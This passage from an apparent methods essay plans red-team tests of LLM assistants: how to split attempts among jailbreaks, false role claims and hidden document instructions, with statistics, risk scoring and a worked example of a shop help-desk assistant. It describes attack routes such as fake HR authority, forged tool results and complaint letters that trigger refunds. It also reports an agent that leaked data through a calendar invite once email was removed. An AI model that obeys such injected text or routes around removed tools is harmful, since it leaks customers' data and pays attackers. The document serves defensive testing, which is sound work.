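PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but the gap is large only in the top row, and even there a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 41 percentage points. The other differences are one or two tasks. The 40 tasks are also not typical. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the team chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model.

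He, Wang and colleagues think the tools kept repeating themselves. Once a tool learns that it can hijack an agent by telling it the user's task is finished, it gets more reward by reusing that trick than by looking for another. Both tools have checks to encourage variety, but the checks compare wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already noticed that it could pass its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

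To test the explanation, the team measured how well the strategies in each collection accounted for a set of unseen attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off near 0.20. The team's own tool, PIPETTE, earns an extra reward for a working attack whose strategy is new, and its collection reached about 0.60. A model did the grading, and the unseen attacks were all of one type, so this is moderate support for the explanation. PISmith's and RL-Hammer's collections also differed in size, and the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of variety. Damianakis and Psounis cite another result of this kind, in which adding attacks clustered on two templates to a model's training raised the success of an unseen attack family from 25.7% to 30.7%.

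A company that rents its model can't retrain it, but its developers still fix the problems the red team reports. If the report lists 50 working injections, all written as if they came from the head of HR, a developer may close all 50 entries with one filter for that impersonation. The report would be more useful if it gave one good example of each technique and its success rate.

### What a given number of attempts can show

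How thinly a team can spread its attempts across different attacks depends partly on how often each attack succeeds. An attack that succeeds with probability *p* per attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of working at least once in *k* independent attempts.

The formula shows when spreading attempts helps. Suppose a team has 100 attempts and ten techniques with an average success rate of 1%. The team doesn't know whether all ten work 1% of the time, or one works 10% of the time and the other nine never work.

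| Chance of at least one success | All 100 attempts on one technique, picked at random | Ten attempts on each technique |
|---|---|---|
| All ten techniques work 1% of the time | 63% | 63% |
| One works 10% of the time, nine never | 10% | 65% |

Spreading attempts across techniques does no harm when the techniques are equally good, and it helps a great deal when success is concentrated in one the team can't identify in advance. If the team already knows which technique works, 100 attempts with it will almost certainly succeed, but they will only confirm what the team knew.

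When every attempt fails, a second formula gives an upper bound on the success rate. An attack with success rate *p* fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large. So after *n* attempts without a success, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the bound for each technique depends on how many techniques the attempts were divided among.

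| Techniques tested | Attempts on each | Upper bound on the success rate of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 300 | 1% |
| 34 | 88 | 3.4% |
| 132 | 22 | About 13% |

A team that tests only one technique can draw a very strong conclusion about it but none about the others. If the team spreads its attempts across all 132 sub-techniques, it tests each one but could miss attacks that work one time in ten. The bound on a technique's success rate also applies only to attempts like those the team made. If a clumsy text fails thirty times, a better text built on the same idea could still work.

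### Where independence fails

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. That can go wrong in several ways.

Repeated attempts may not differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which one attack sent the same encoded text a hundred times to a model with its randomness turned off. The replies could differ only through small quirks of the computing system, so the hundred attempts gave little more information than one. The recommended check is to divide the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means the attempts varied, but if it is low, the team should change the text or restore the randomness setting that real users get.

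Scenarios also differ in difficulty. If attacks succeed 10% of the time on one scenario in ten and never on the rest, the average rate is 1%. The formula then predicts that 100 attempts at each scenario will break 63% of them, but they will actually break 10%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds this pattern in real data. For any single jailbreak request, the chance of failing every time shrinks as the formula predicts, but the average of that chance over many requests shrinks much more slowly. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats repeated attempts at one request separately from attempts that each draw a new request at random. A team can put the average rate straight into the formula only in the second case.

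An adaptive attacker deliberately breaks the assumption by using each failure to improve the next attempt. The application may also change. It might save a suspicious note to memory or suspend the account, and every later attempt would then fail for the same reason. If a filter blocks the tester's account after attempt 20, the other 280 failures in a run of 300 provide no evidence about the attack, and the true bound is closer to 14% than 1%. Testers can catch this by periodically sending an ordinary request to check whether the application still answers normally.

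### Letting early results steer the search

A team can adjust the division as results come in instead of fixing it in advance. Statisticians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines pays best while spending money on them. *RedTWIZ* (2025) applies it to red teaming, treating each attack strategy as a machine and each successful attack as a payout. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies the same problem for a fixed library of jailbreaks and also counts what each attack costs to run.

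A planner rewarded only for successful attacks can neglect a strategy that works. In one of RedTWIZ's comparisons, a planner tried each strategy 29 times against a small Llama model, and a strategy based on coding requests succeeded 16 times. Another planner never tried the coding strategy but still reached high success rates, so those rates alone would not have shown that the strategy was dangerous.

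A team that cares about coverage can instead send its attempts where a new kind of success is most likely. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated that chance by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of attempts. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses their estimate to decide which source to search next, and *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing, where the kinds are program behaviours.

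Suppose 300 attempts with varied documents have fooled the recruiting assistant nine times: four with claims of authority, three with fake tool results, one with a fictional frame and one in French. Two techniques have succeeded only once, so the chance that the next attempt reveals another working technique is about 2/300, or 0.7%. The team should expect to make about 150 more attempts before finding one. It might instead use those attempts to measure how often the fake tool results work. The estimate assumes that later attempts resemble the earlier ones, so a tester with a new idea should still try it.

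### Why success rates of different families are hard to compare

Running 100 jailbreaks, 100 role prompts and 100 hidden instructions usually won't show which family should get the remaining testing hours, even if one has the highest success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues explain why by describing a medical trial that compares two-year survival with a new drug to three-year survival without it. Both figures may be accurate, but their difference doesn't measure the drug's effect. For a fair comparison, the two rates must describe the same sort of quantity, and each must measure it accurately. That requires stating what counts as success, the set of goals and the conditions for the attacker. The three attack families tend to differ on all of these.

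| | Jailbreaks | Role prompts | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual goal | A reply that safety training forbids | Data or an action beyond the account's rights | An action or answer that serves an outsider |
| Real attacker's attempts | Many, with every reply visible | Many, until someone reads the logs | Often one per document, with no reply visible |
| Usual judge | A person or model reading the reply | The log of tool calls | The log, or a comparison with a clean document |

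Easy goals inflate an attack's success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a published study had used as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two acceptable. A model that answered all ten would have scored as completely jailbroken. The choice of goals also complicates ASPIRE's results on AgentDojo, where it succeeded in 52.4% of tests and rival tools succeeded in at most 0.7%. The rivals had to reach the benchmark's goals during the benchmark's tasks, while ASPIRE chose its own goals and wrote the user's request as well. Some of its lead must come from better searching, but some probably comes from choosing what to attempt.

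The number of attempts allowed per scenario can change which attack ranks as more successful. Suppose a team reports that jailbreaks worked in 30% of scenarios, with 20 attempts at each, and that hidden instructions worked in 4% of attempts. If attempts are independent and scenarios equally hard, hidden instructions would work in 56% of scenarios after 20 attempts, and the jailbreaks' 30% corresponds to 1.8% per attempt. Attempts also differ in how much computation they take. In the AutoPI study, one attempt took 0.6 seconds of graphics-processor time with AutoPI and 14.5 with a rival, PIMiner, whose attacking model writes about ten thousand tokens each time.

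Judges add errors that differ between attack families, because checking a log of tool calls rarely counts a refusal as a success, while using a model to grade replies often does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a false success can also cut testing short, since many tools stop as soon as their judge reports a success. The tool then abandons a scenario it might have broken a few attempts later, and regrading the replies with a better judge can't recover the missing attempts. Nasr and colleagues kept each defence's original tests and warn readers not to rank the twelve defences by their results.

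Two families of attack can be compared fairly when both can reach the same goal. The team could plant a fictional salary record and try to extract it first by having a recruiter falsely claim a higher status, then by hiding an instruction in a CV that the HR manager opens. If both attacks get the same number of attempts and the same check of the tool log, their success rates are comparable. Likewise, a tester could ask for an insult about an applicant in the chat window, then hide the same request in a document. No single goal suits all three families well, because extracting the salary record doesn't test safety training and eliciting the insult doesn't test permissions.

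### From techniques to attack families

AutoPI, ASPIRE and PIPETTE all compare prompt injection methods. None of them tests whether a team should divide its attempts among jailbreaks, role prompts and hidden instructions, so applying their results to that choice requires inference.

Some of this reasoning also applies to choosing between attack families. A team seldom knows in advance which family its application is weak against, and the example with ten techniques works just as well with three families. The case for variety may even be stronger between families, because they cross different boundaries. A filter for fake system messages might stop several injection techniques, but it won't make the salary database check a recruiter's login. Damianakis and Psounis also cite some evidence from jailbreak research, in which models trained on a wider range of attack skills resisted unseen attacks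 better, with the same number of training examples. The sources reviewed here include no comparable study of role prompts that gain extra permissions.

Other parts carry over badly. Techniques within a family are roughly interchangeable to an attacker, who only needs one that works, but different families lead to different harms. A team can't tell from a success rate or a count of techniques whether a leaked salary file is worse than an abusive reply. It can also rule out some families without attacking the model. If calling the tools directly shows that each one checks the user's own credentials, testing 34 ways to claim a false status would waste attempts, even if it achieved high coverage.

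The inference is strong enough to justify trying every family that the design leaves open before concentrating on one. Sixty varied attempts at each of three families would use 180 of a team's 3,000 attempts. If all sixty attempts in a family failed, the team could put the success rate of that mix of attempts below about 5%, which rules out an easy weakness but not one that a patient attacker would find.

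## A test plan worked through for three versions of one assistant

A hypothetical online shop wants to test its help-desk assistant and can make 600 attack attempts. The shop rents its model from a large developer. Customers chat with the assistant on the website, and support staff use it through an internal page. The shop is choosing between three designs for the assistant.

Version A answers questions from the shop's public help pages and has no other tools.

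Version B can also look up staff-only records, such as fraud warnings and notes on customers, for anyone who has signed in. It makes every lookup through one shared account that can read everything. The prompt includes a line identifying the user as a customer or an employee, and the developer has told the model to show the records only to employees.

Version C passes the user's own login to every tool, and software checks that login before returning a record or paying a refund. Only employees can issue refunds. Customers send in receipts and complaint letters, which the assistant reads when an employee opens a claim. It can then use the employee's permissions to pay a refund and reply to the customer.

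### Harms, writers and permissions

The team first lists the harm that could occur in each version. It then asks who can write text that the model reads, and what stops a user from getting more than they are entitled to.

| Version | Harms | Who can write text the model reads | What enforces permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Abusive or dangerous replies under the shop's name | Anyone, in the chat; only the web team, on the help pages | Nothing, because everyone may see everything |
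| B | The same, and leaks of staff-only records | Anyone, in the chat; only employees, in the records | The model, following its prompt |
| C | The same as A, and false refunds or leaks of other customers' details | Anyone, in the chat or in a document | Software that checks the user's login |

The column on who can write text is the easiest to get wrong. Outsiders can write text that version A reads if the help pages show customer reviews, and text that version B reads if employees paste customers' emails into their notes. Reading twenty real pages and twenty records is a better check than asking the developer.

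### Scoring the three families

The team rates each attack family from 0 to 3 on three scales and multiplies the ratings. Chance of success measures how likely the model is to do what the attacker wants. If software then blocks the result, the team lowers the consequence rating and leaves the chance of success unchanged.

| Rating | Exposure | Chance of success | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The attack has no way in, or nothing to gain | The model cannot carry out the attack | No harm |
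| 1 | A few trusted people could try it | Good evidence shows that it rarely works | An embarrassing reply or a blocked request |
| 2 | Anyone with an account could try it | It works sometimes, or nobody knows | A limited loss |
| 3 | Anyone could try it | It works often | Private data or substantial sums reach the wrong person |

| Family | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 |
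| Role prompts | 0 | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 0 | 0 | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 |

Jailbreaks get the same scores in every version. Exposure is 3 because the chat is open to anyone. The chance of success is 2 because the developer's published results may not apply to the shop's prompt and filters. The consequence is 1 because the shop's adult customers could get similar text elsewhere, so the main harm is embarrassment. If a jailbreak also exposed staff records in version B, the team would count the leak only under role prompts.

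Role prompts score 0 in version A because every user may see the same pages, so a false claim about one's role gains nothing. In version B, exposure is 2 because the lookup works only for signed-in users. The chance of success is 2 because models differ widely in how well they follow such rules and nobody has tested this one. The consequence is 3 because the database will return any record the model requests through the shared account. Version C has the same users and the same model, so the first two ratings stay at 2. The consequence falls to 1 because the software rejects a customer's request for a refund or for another person's record, even if the model accepts a false claim about the user's role.

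Hidden instructions score 0 in versions A and B because outsiders cannot change the pages or records. In version C, anyone can send a document, so exposure is 3. The chance of success is 2 for lack of evidence about this application. The consequence is 3 because the login check identifies the user as an employee who is allowed to issue refunds and read customers' details.

Because the scores are multiplied, a single zero makes the result zero, so a zero needs to be based on a fact about the design. If the team only doubts that anyone would try the attack, the score should be 1.

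These scores lead to three different plans. Version A needs only jailbreak tests, and probably far fewer than 600. In version B, the team should report the shared account on the first day, since the fault is visible without an attack. If the shop wants to know how easily customers could exploit it, the team could give each open family 60 attempts and divide the other 480 in proportion to score. Jailbreaks would get 220 attempts and role prompts 380. The role-prompt attempts would cover two of the paired-account tests described earlier, at 138 runs each, and leave 104 for other wordings.

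### Dividing 600 attempts for version C

All three families are open in version C. The team gives each 60 attempts and divides the remaining 420 in proportion to score. A family with score *s* gets

60 + 420 × *s* / (6 + 4 + 18).

| Family | Score | Share of the 420 | Total attempts | Upper bound if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 6 | 90 | 150 | 2% |
| Role prompts | 4 | 60 | 120 | 2.5% |
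| Hidden instructions | 18 | 270 | 330 | 0.9% |

The last column uses the 3/*n* rule for *n* failures in a row, at 95% confidence.

If all 330 document attempts fail, the team has good evidence that an ordinary fraudster's first try will probably fail too, but not that the shop is safe. If fraudsters sent 5,000 documents a year and 0.9% of them worked, 45 would succeed. The evidence is weaker for any single kind of injection. The 330 attempts, split evenly over the six classes in Damianakis and Psounis's catalogue, come to 55 per class, which gives an upper bound of about 5% on each class's success rate.

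If all 150 jailbreaks failed, the result would put the success rate for that mix of jailbreaks below 2%. If most of them were single messages, we would learn little about long conversations.

The full paired-account test for role prompts needs slightly more than 120 attempts. With 120, the team can run the customer's request 50 times with the claim and 50 times without it, and the employee's request ten times each way. That gives a 92% chance of catching a claim that works 5% of the time. Zero successes would show that customers' claims seldom get through the whole system, but calling the tools directly with a customer's login would give better evidence that the records are safe.

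Zero successes can also mean that the team checked for the wrong thing. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested a defence that removed dangerous tools from an office agent running on GPT-4o mini. The measured attack success rate fell from 40% to zero. But in one run the agent, unable to send email, passed on the information by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event, which the benchmark missed because it checked only for an email. In version C, a check that covers only the refund tool would miss an agent that issues store credit or changes the account that refunds go to. The team should use a made-up account number and address for the attacker and search every tool call for both.

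### Changing the estimates

The least certain rating is the 2 for hidden instructions' chance of success. A 1 might be fairer if the shop rents one of the most resistant models and has tested its own document converter. Hidden instructions would then score 3 × 1 × 3 = 9, still ahead of jailbreaks at 6 and role prompts at 4. Hidden instructions would get 259 attempts, jailbreaks 193 and role prompts 148.

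If an employee also had to approve every refund over £50 and every outgoing message, most attacks that still succeeded would do little harm. The consequence rating for instructions hidden in documents would fall to 2 and their score to 6, the same as for jailbreaks. Those two families would each get about 218 attempts, and role prompts would get 165. If the employee approved only refunds, the lower rating would not be justified, because the assistant could still send one customer's details to another.

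It is debatable whether approval belongs under consequence. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, raises a similar doubt about an engineering method that lowers a hazard's score when people can detect it. He asks whether being detectable makes a hazard less severe. At the shop, approval mainly lowers the chance that a bad refund goes through. The team can count it under either heading, but not both.

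### Why multiplying ratings can mislead

The ratings from 0 to 3 are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not the distance between ranks. A consequence rated 3 is worse than one rated 1, but not necessarily three times as bad. Krisper points out that multiplication is undefined on such a scale, even though the ranks are written as numbers.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the mathematics of tables that combine a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. It finds that typical tables can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%), and that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The standard rates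 the first as a medium risk and the second as high, even though the first spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

In Cox's worst case, frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and decisions based on the table can be worse than random. Version C may well fit this case, since people often try to make chatbots swear and few send in forged claims.

The choice of numbers can change the order too. Suppose a weaker version of C could read documents but not issue refunds or see records. Hidden instructions might then score 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, below role prompts at 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. If the team had numbered the same four ranks 0, 1, 2 and 5, hidden instructions would score 5 and role prompts would still score 4, so the order would reverse even though the assistant was the same. A review of 30 papers that use risk matrices, summarised by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers,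 calls the matrices' rankings arbitrary and says no standard governs how to use the scores.

The car industry has long multiplied three ratings: a failure's severity, its probability and how likely later tests are to detect it. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls this method seriously flawed. One of its complaints is that very different failures can get the same product, as hidden instructions and jailbreaks did above when they tied at 6. Another is that small changes have uneven effects. In version C, raising the rating for chance of success from 2 to 3 adds 9 points to hidden instructions but only 3 to jailbreaks.

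Krisper would replace the ratings with estimated quantities and their uncertainty. For the tie at 6, the shop might guess that 5% of 2,000 jailbreak attempts a year would succeed and that each success would cost £5 in staff time, for a total of £500. It might also expect 400 malicious documents a year, of which 1% would each win a £40 refund, for a total of £160. But if someone posted a working document on a forum and 10,000 people sent it in, the same 1% success rate would cost £4,000. These figures are invented, and a real team's guesses might be little better, but they show that which attack costs more can depend on whether one spreads. None of the three ratings captures that.

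The criticism is serious, but it matters less for a test plan than for a repair budget. Each open family gets 60 attempts regardless of its score, so a wrong score shifts effort without leaving a family untested, unless the family was wrongly scored zero. The proportional split is harder to defend, since it treats a score of 18 as four and a half times a score of 4. A team that accepts Cox's argument could use the scores only to rank the families, then give them fixed shares of the remaining 420 attempts, such as 50%, 30% and 20%. Hidden instructions would get 270 attempts in total, jailbreaks 186 and role prompts 144. This division is as reasonable as the first, which gave hidden instructions 330, so that exact figure deserves little weight.

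### Whether established scoring systems do better

DREAD, an early Microsoft method, rates a threat from 0 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and takes the average. An average avoids the sudden jumps of a product, but it can stay high even when one rating is zero. A trick that did no damage but got 10 on everything else would score 8. Role prompts in version A could therefore get a respectable score even though an attacker would gain nothing from them.

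DREAD also distinguishes poorly between attacks on LLMs. In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) scored 50 attacks for the education sector and rated 4 critical, 32 high, 14 medium and none low. They describe the ratings as subjective and expect other experts to score the attacks differently. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied DREAD and three other systems to 56 attacks. The DREAD scores for damage were nearly always 7, 8 or 9. Under CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, 55 of the 56 attacks got the same value for the route of attack.

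The scores may be similar partly because of the method. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged ratings from three language models and checked the reasoning by hand, and one model at first gave two attacks identical scores. They also rated the attacks without a particular application in mind. A jailbreak's damage depends on what the application can do, so there was little basis for scoring the attacks differently. The shop's scores vary more because they describe particular designs.

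Human raters also have trouble. *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, says people cannot agree on what makes damage a 6 rather than a 7, even though a cut-off at 6.5 makes the difference matter. Discoverability can go from 1 to 10 overnight if someone publishes the flaw. Shostack (2019) argues in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* that a team with consistent DREAD scores must have added something of its own, perhaps examples of a 3 and a 7. The shop's team can write an example from its own application beside each rating.

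Microsoft moved from DREAD to a "bug bar", which lists the outcomes that belong at each level of severity. Microsoft's bar rates a flaw that bypasses a security feature as "Important" by default. The shop could write its own bar, with any refund paid on a stranger's instructions at the top level. It would then not need to calculate scores, though someone would still have to decide which outcomes belong at each level.

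OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant for agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to March 2026. It starts from a CVSS score and adds part of the distance to 10. The assessor rates ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, tools and memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up to get *F*. The score is

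[CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × *F*/10 × *T*] × *M*,

where *T* reflects whether anyone has exploited the flaw, with a default of 0.97, and *M* is 1 for weak protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose hidden instructions in version C have a CVSS score of 6 and the ten features add up to 5. The result is 6 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 7.94, which rounds to 7.9 and counts as high. Partial protection would bring it down to 6.6, which is medium.

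OWASP acknowledges part of Cox's criticism. It warns that the distances between scores have no fixed meaning, and it tells users never to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal. It also calls the lowest value of *M* provisional. But the formula itself adds and multiplies ratings that are just as ordinal, so the warning doesn't make the calculation valid. The formula also narrows the differences between attacks on the same assistant. If *F* is 5 for all of them, two attacks 4 points apart on CVSS end up about 2 points apart.

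The scoring formula can affect an attack's severity score more than the choice of attack does. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of a payment system for agents, used AIVSS version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the agent's score. One attack, which reused a valid payment authorisation, had a CVSS score of 8.9 and an agent score of 5.0 in a multi-agent system. The combined score was 6.7, so accounting for the agent made the attack look less severe. In version 0.8, the agent's features never lower the score. A CVSS score of 8.9, an *F* of 5 and weak protections give 9.4, which is critical.

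AIVSS is more useful to the shop for describing a flaw after the tests than for choosing which tests to run. OWASP's team is also working on decision trees, which use a series of questions to set a priority. These would suit test planning better, because the shop can answer a question like "Can an outsider write text that the model reads?" without calculating a score.

### Spreading the attempts over a ten-item list

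The team could instead have given each risk in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications 60 attempts. Jailbreaks, role prompts and hidden instructions can all fall under prompt injection, so each might get only 20. If hidden instructions work 1% of the time, the team would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one success in 20 attempts, compared with 96% in 330. Tests for excessive agency and leaked data would probably add some document attacks, but even 60 in total would raise the chance to only 45%.

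Some of the other attempts would test little. For example, checking the supply chain calls for an inventory of components, and 60 prompts are a poor substitute for one.

But the even plan would catch failures that the scored plan leaves out. Sixty ordinary questions about returns might show that the assistant invents a longer refund period, which could cost the shop more than any attack. A few very long requests would show whether one user can run up a large bill. The team should add a small test for each relevant extra item on the list, without giving every item the same number of attempts. Thirty questions about returns and ten very long requests would use 40 of the 600 attempts.

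### Attacks that combine families

A customer of version C might tell the chat assistant that she is a regional manager who has approved her own refund. The software blocks the payment, but if the assistant saves a summary of the chat to her claim, an employee's assistant may read "regional manager approved refund" the next day and issue the refund using the employee's permissions. The role prompt does no harm on its own, and a team that tests only uploaded documents will miss the saved summary.

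Nagaraja and Bahsi would score the complete path through an attack tree, using the impact of the goal at the top. They think this also answers Mansour Bahar and Wazan's criticism, because paths through a particular system differ more than isolated attacks do. On the shop's scale, the path has an exposure of 2, a chance of success of 1 because both steps must work, and a consequence of 3. The path therefore scores 6, which is higher than the score for role prompts alone.

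Testing the steps separately saves attempts. Suppose the false note gets into the summary 10% of the time, and the employee's assistant acts on such a note 20% of the time. The whole path then works 2% of the time, so 60 complete runs have a 70% chance of producing at least one success. If the team instead spends 30 attempts on each step, writing the note by hand for the second, it has about a 96% chance of seeing both steps work. If the employee's assistant never acts on the note, it hardly matters whether the note can get into the summary. If both steps work, the team should run the complete path a few times, because the note that ends up in the summary may be less convincing than the one the tester wrote.

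Hidden instructions can also contain a jailbreak. For example, text hidden in a letter of complaint could make the assistant write abuse in its reply to the customer. The team can use 60 of the 330 attempts for combined attacks like this, since most of them are in documents or saved notes.

People should read the logs of these attacks themselves. Owiredu-Ashley grades an agent's actions on seven levels, from no harm to a chain of increasingly harmful steps. Three models' ratings of the same logs mostly matched those of his rule-based program, but all three models rated every such chain as a single leak. The scale covers only actions, so an abusive letter needs a separate judgement.

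### Moving attempts after a pilot

The first 60 attempts with each attack family are a pilot. Before it starts, the team writes down how the results will change the ratings, so nobody can argue afterwards for a favourite attack.

| Successes in 60 attempts | New rating for chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 5 | 2 |
| 6 or more | 3 |

The rating never drops to 0, whatever the result, because an attack that works 2% of the time has a 30% chance of failing 60 times in a row. Suppose the pilot produces seven successful jailbreaks, no successful role prompts and one false refund from a document. The scores become 9 for jailbreaks, 2 for role prompts and 18 for documents. The remaining 420 attempts divide into 130, 29 and 261, for totals of 190, 89 and 321.

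The formula now gives jailbreaks 40 more attempts because they work, but more successes would only confirm a problem the shop already knows about. The team should use further jailbreak attempts only to try new techniques, and keep at least 60 attempts to test the repair.

The team should tell the developer about the false refund the same day, because the best repair may be to stop the assistant from paying refunds while it reads customers' documents. If the developer does that, the team should give hidden instructions a new consequence rating and use the remaining attempts on the repaired version.

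The team should also look at blocked attempts. If a document makes the assistant request a £900 refund and a spending limit stops it, the success rate stays at zero, but the attempt is one level above no harm on Owiredu-Ashley's scale. The team should next try a £40 refund, to stay under the limit.

When the team tests a repair, it should compare the worst outcomes as well as the attack success rates. In another of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, marking untrusted text lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs that reached the two most harmful levels rose from one to three. Such small numbers could easily be chance, but they are still a reason to read every attack that still succeeded before calling a defence an improvement.

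The results also go out of date. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that a new model version, an edited prompt or a change in the documents can make an application fail a test it previously passed, even if its code hasn't changed. The shop can save the attacks that worked and a sample of those that failed, and rerun them after each such change. If the developer adds a tool or a new source of text, the team also has to redo the ratings, starting with the ratings of zero.
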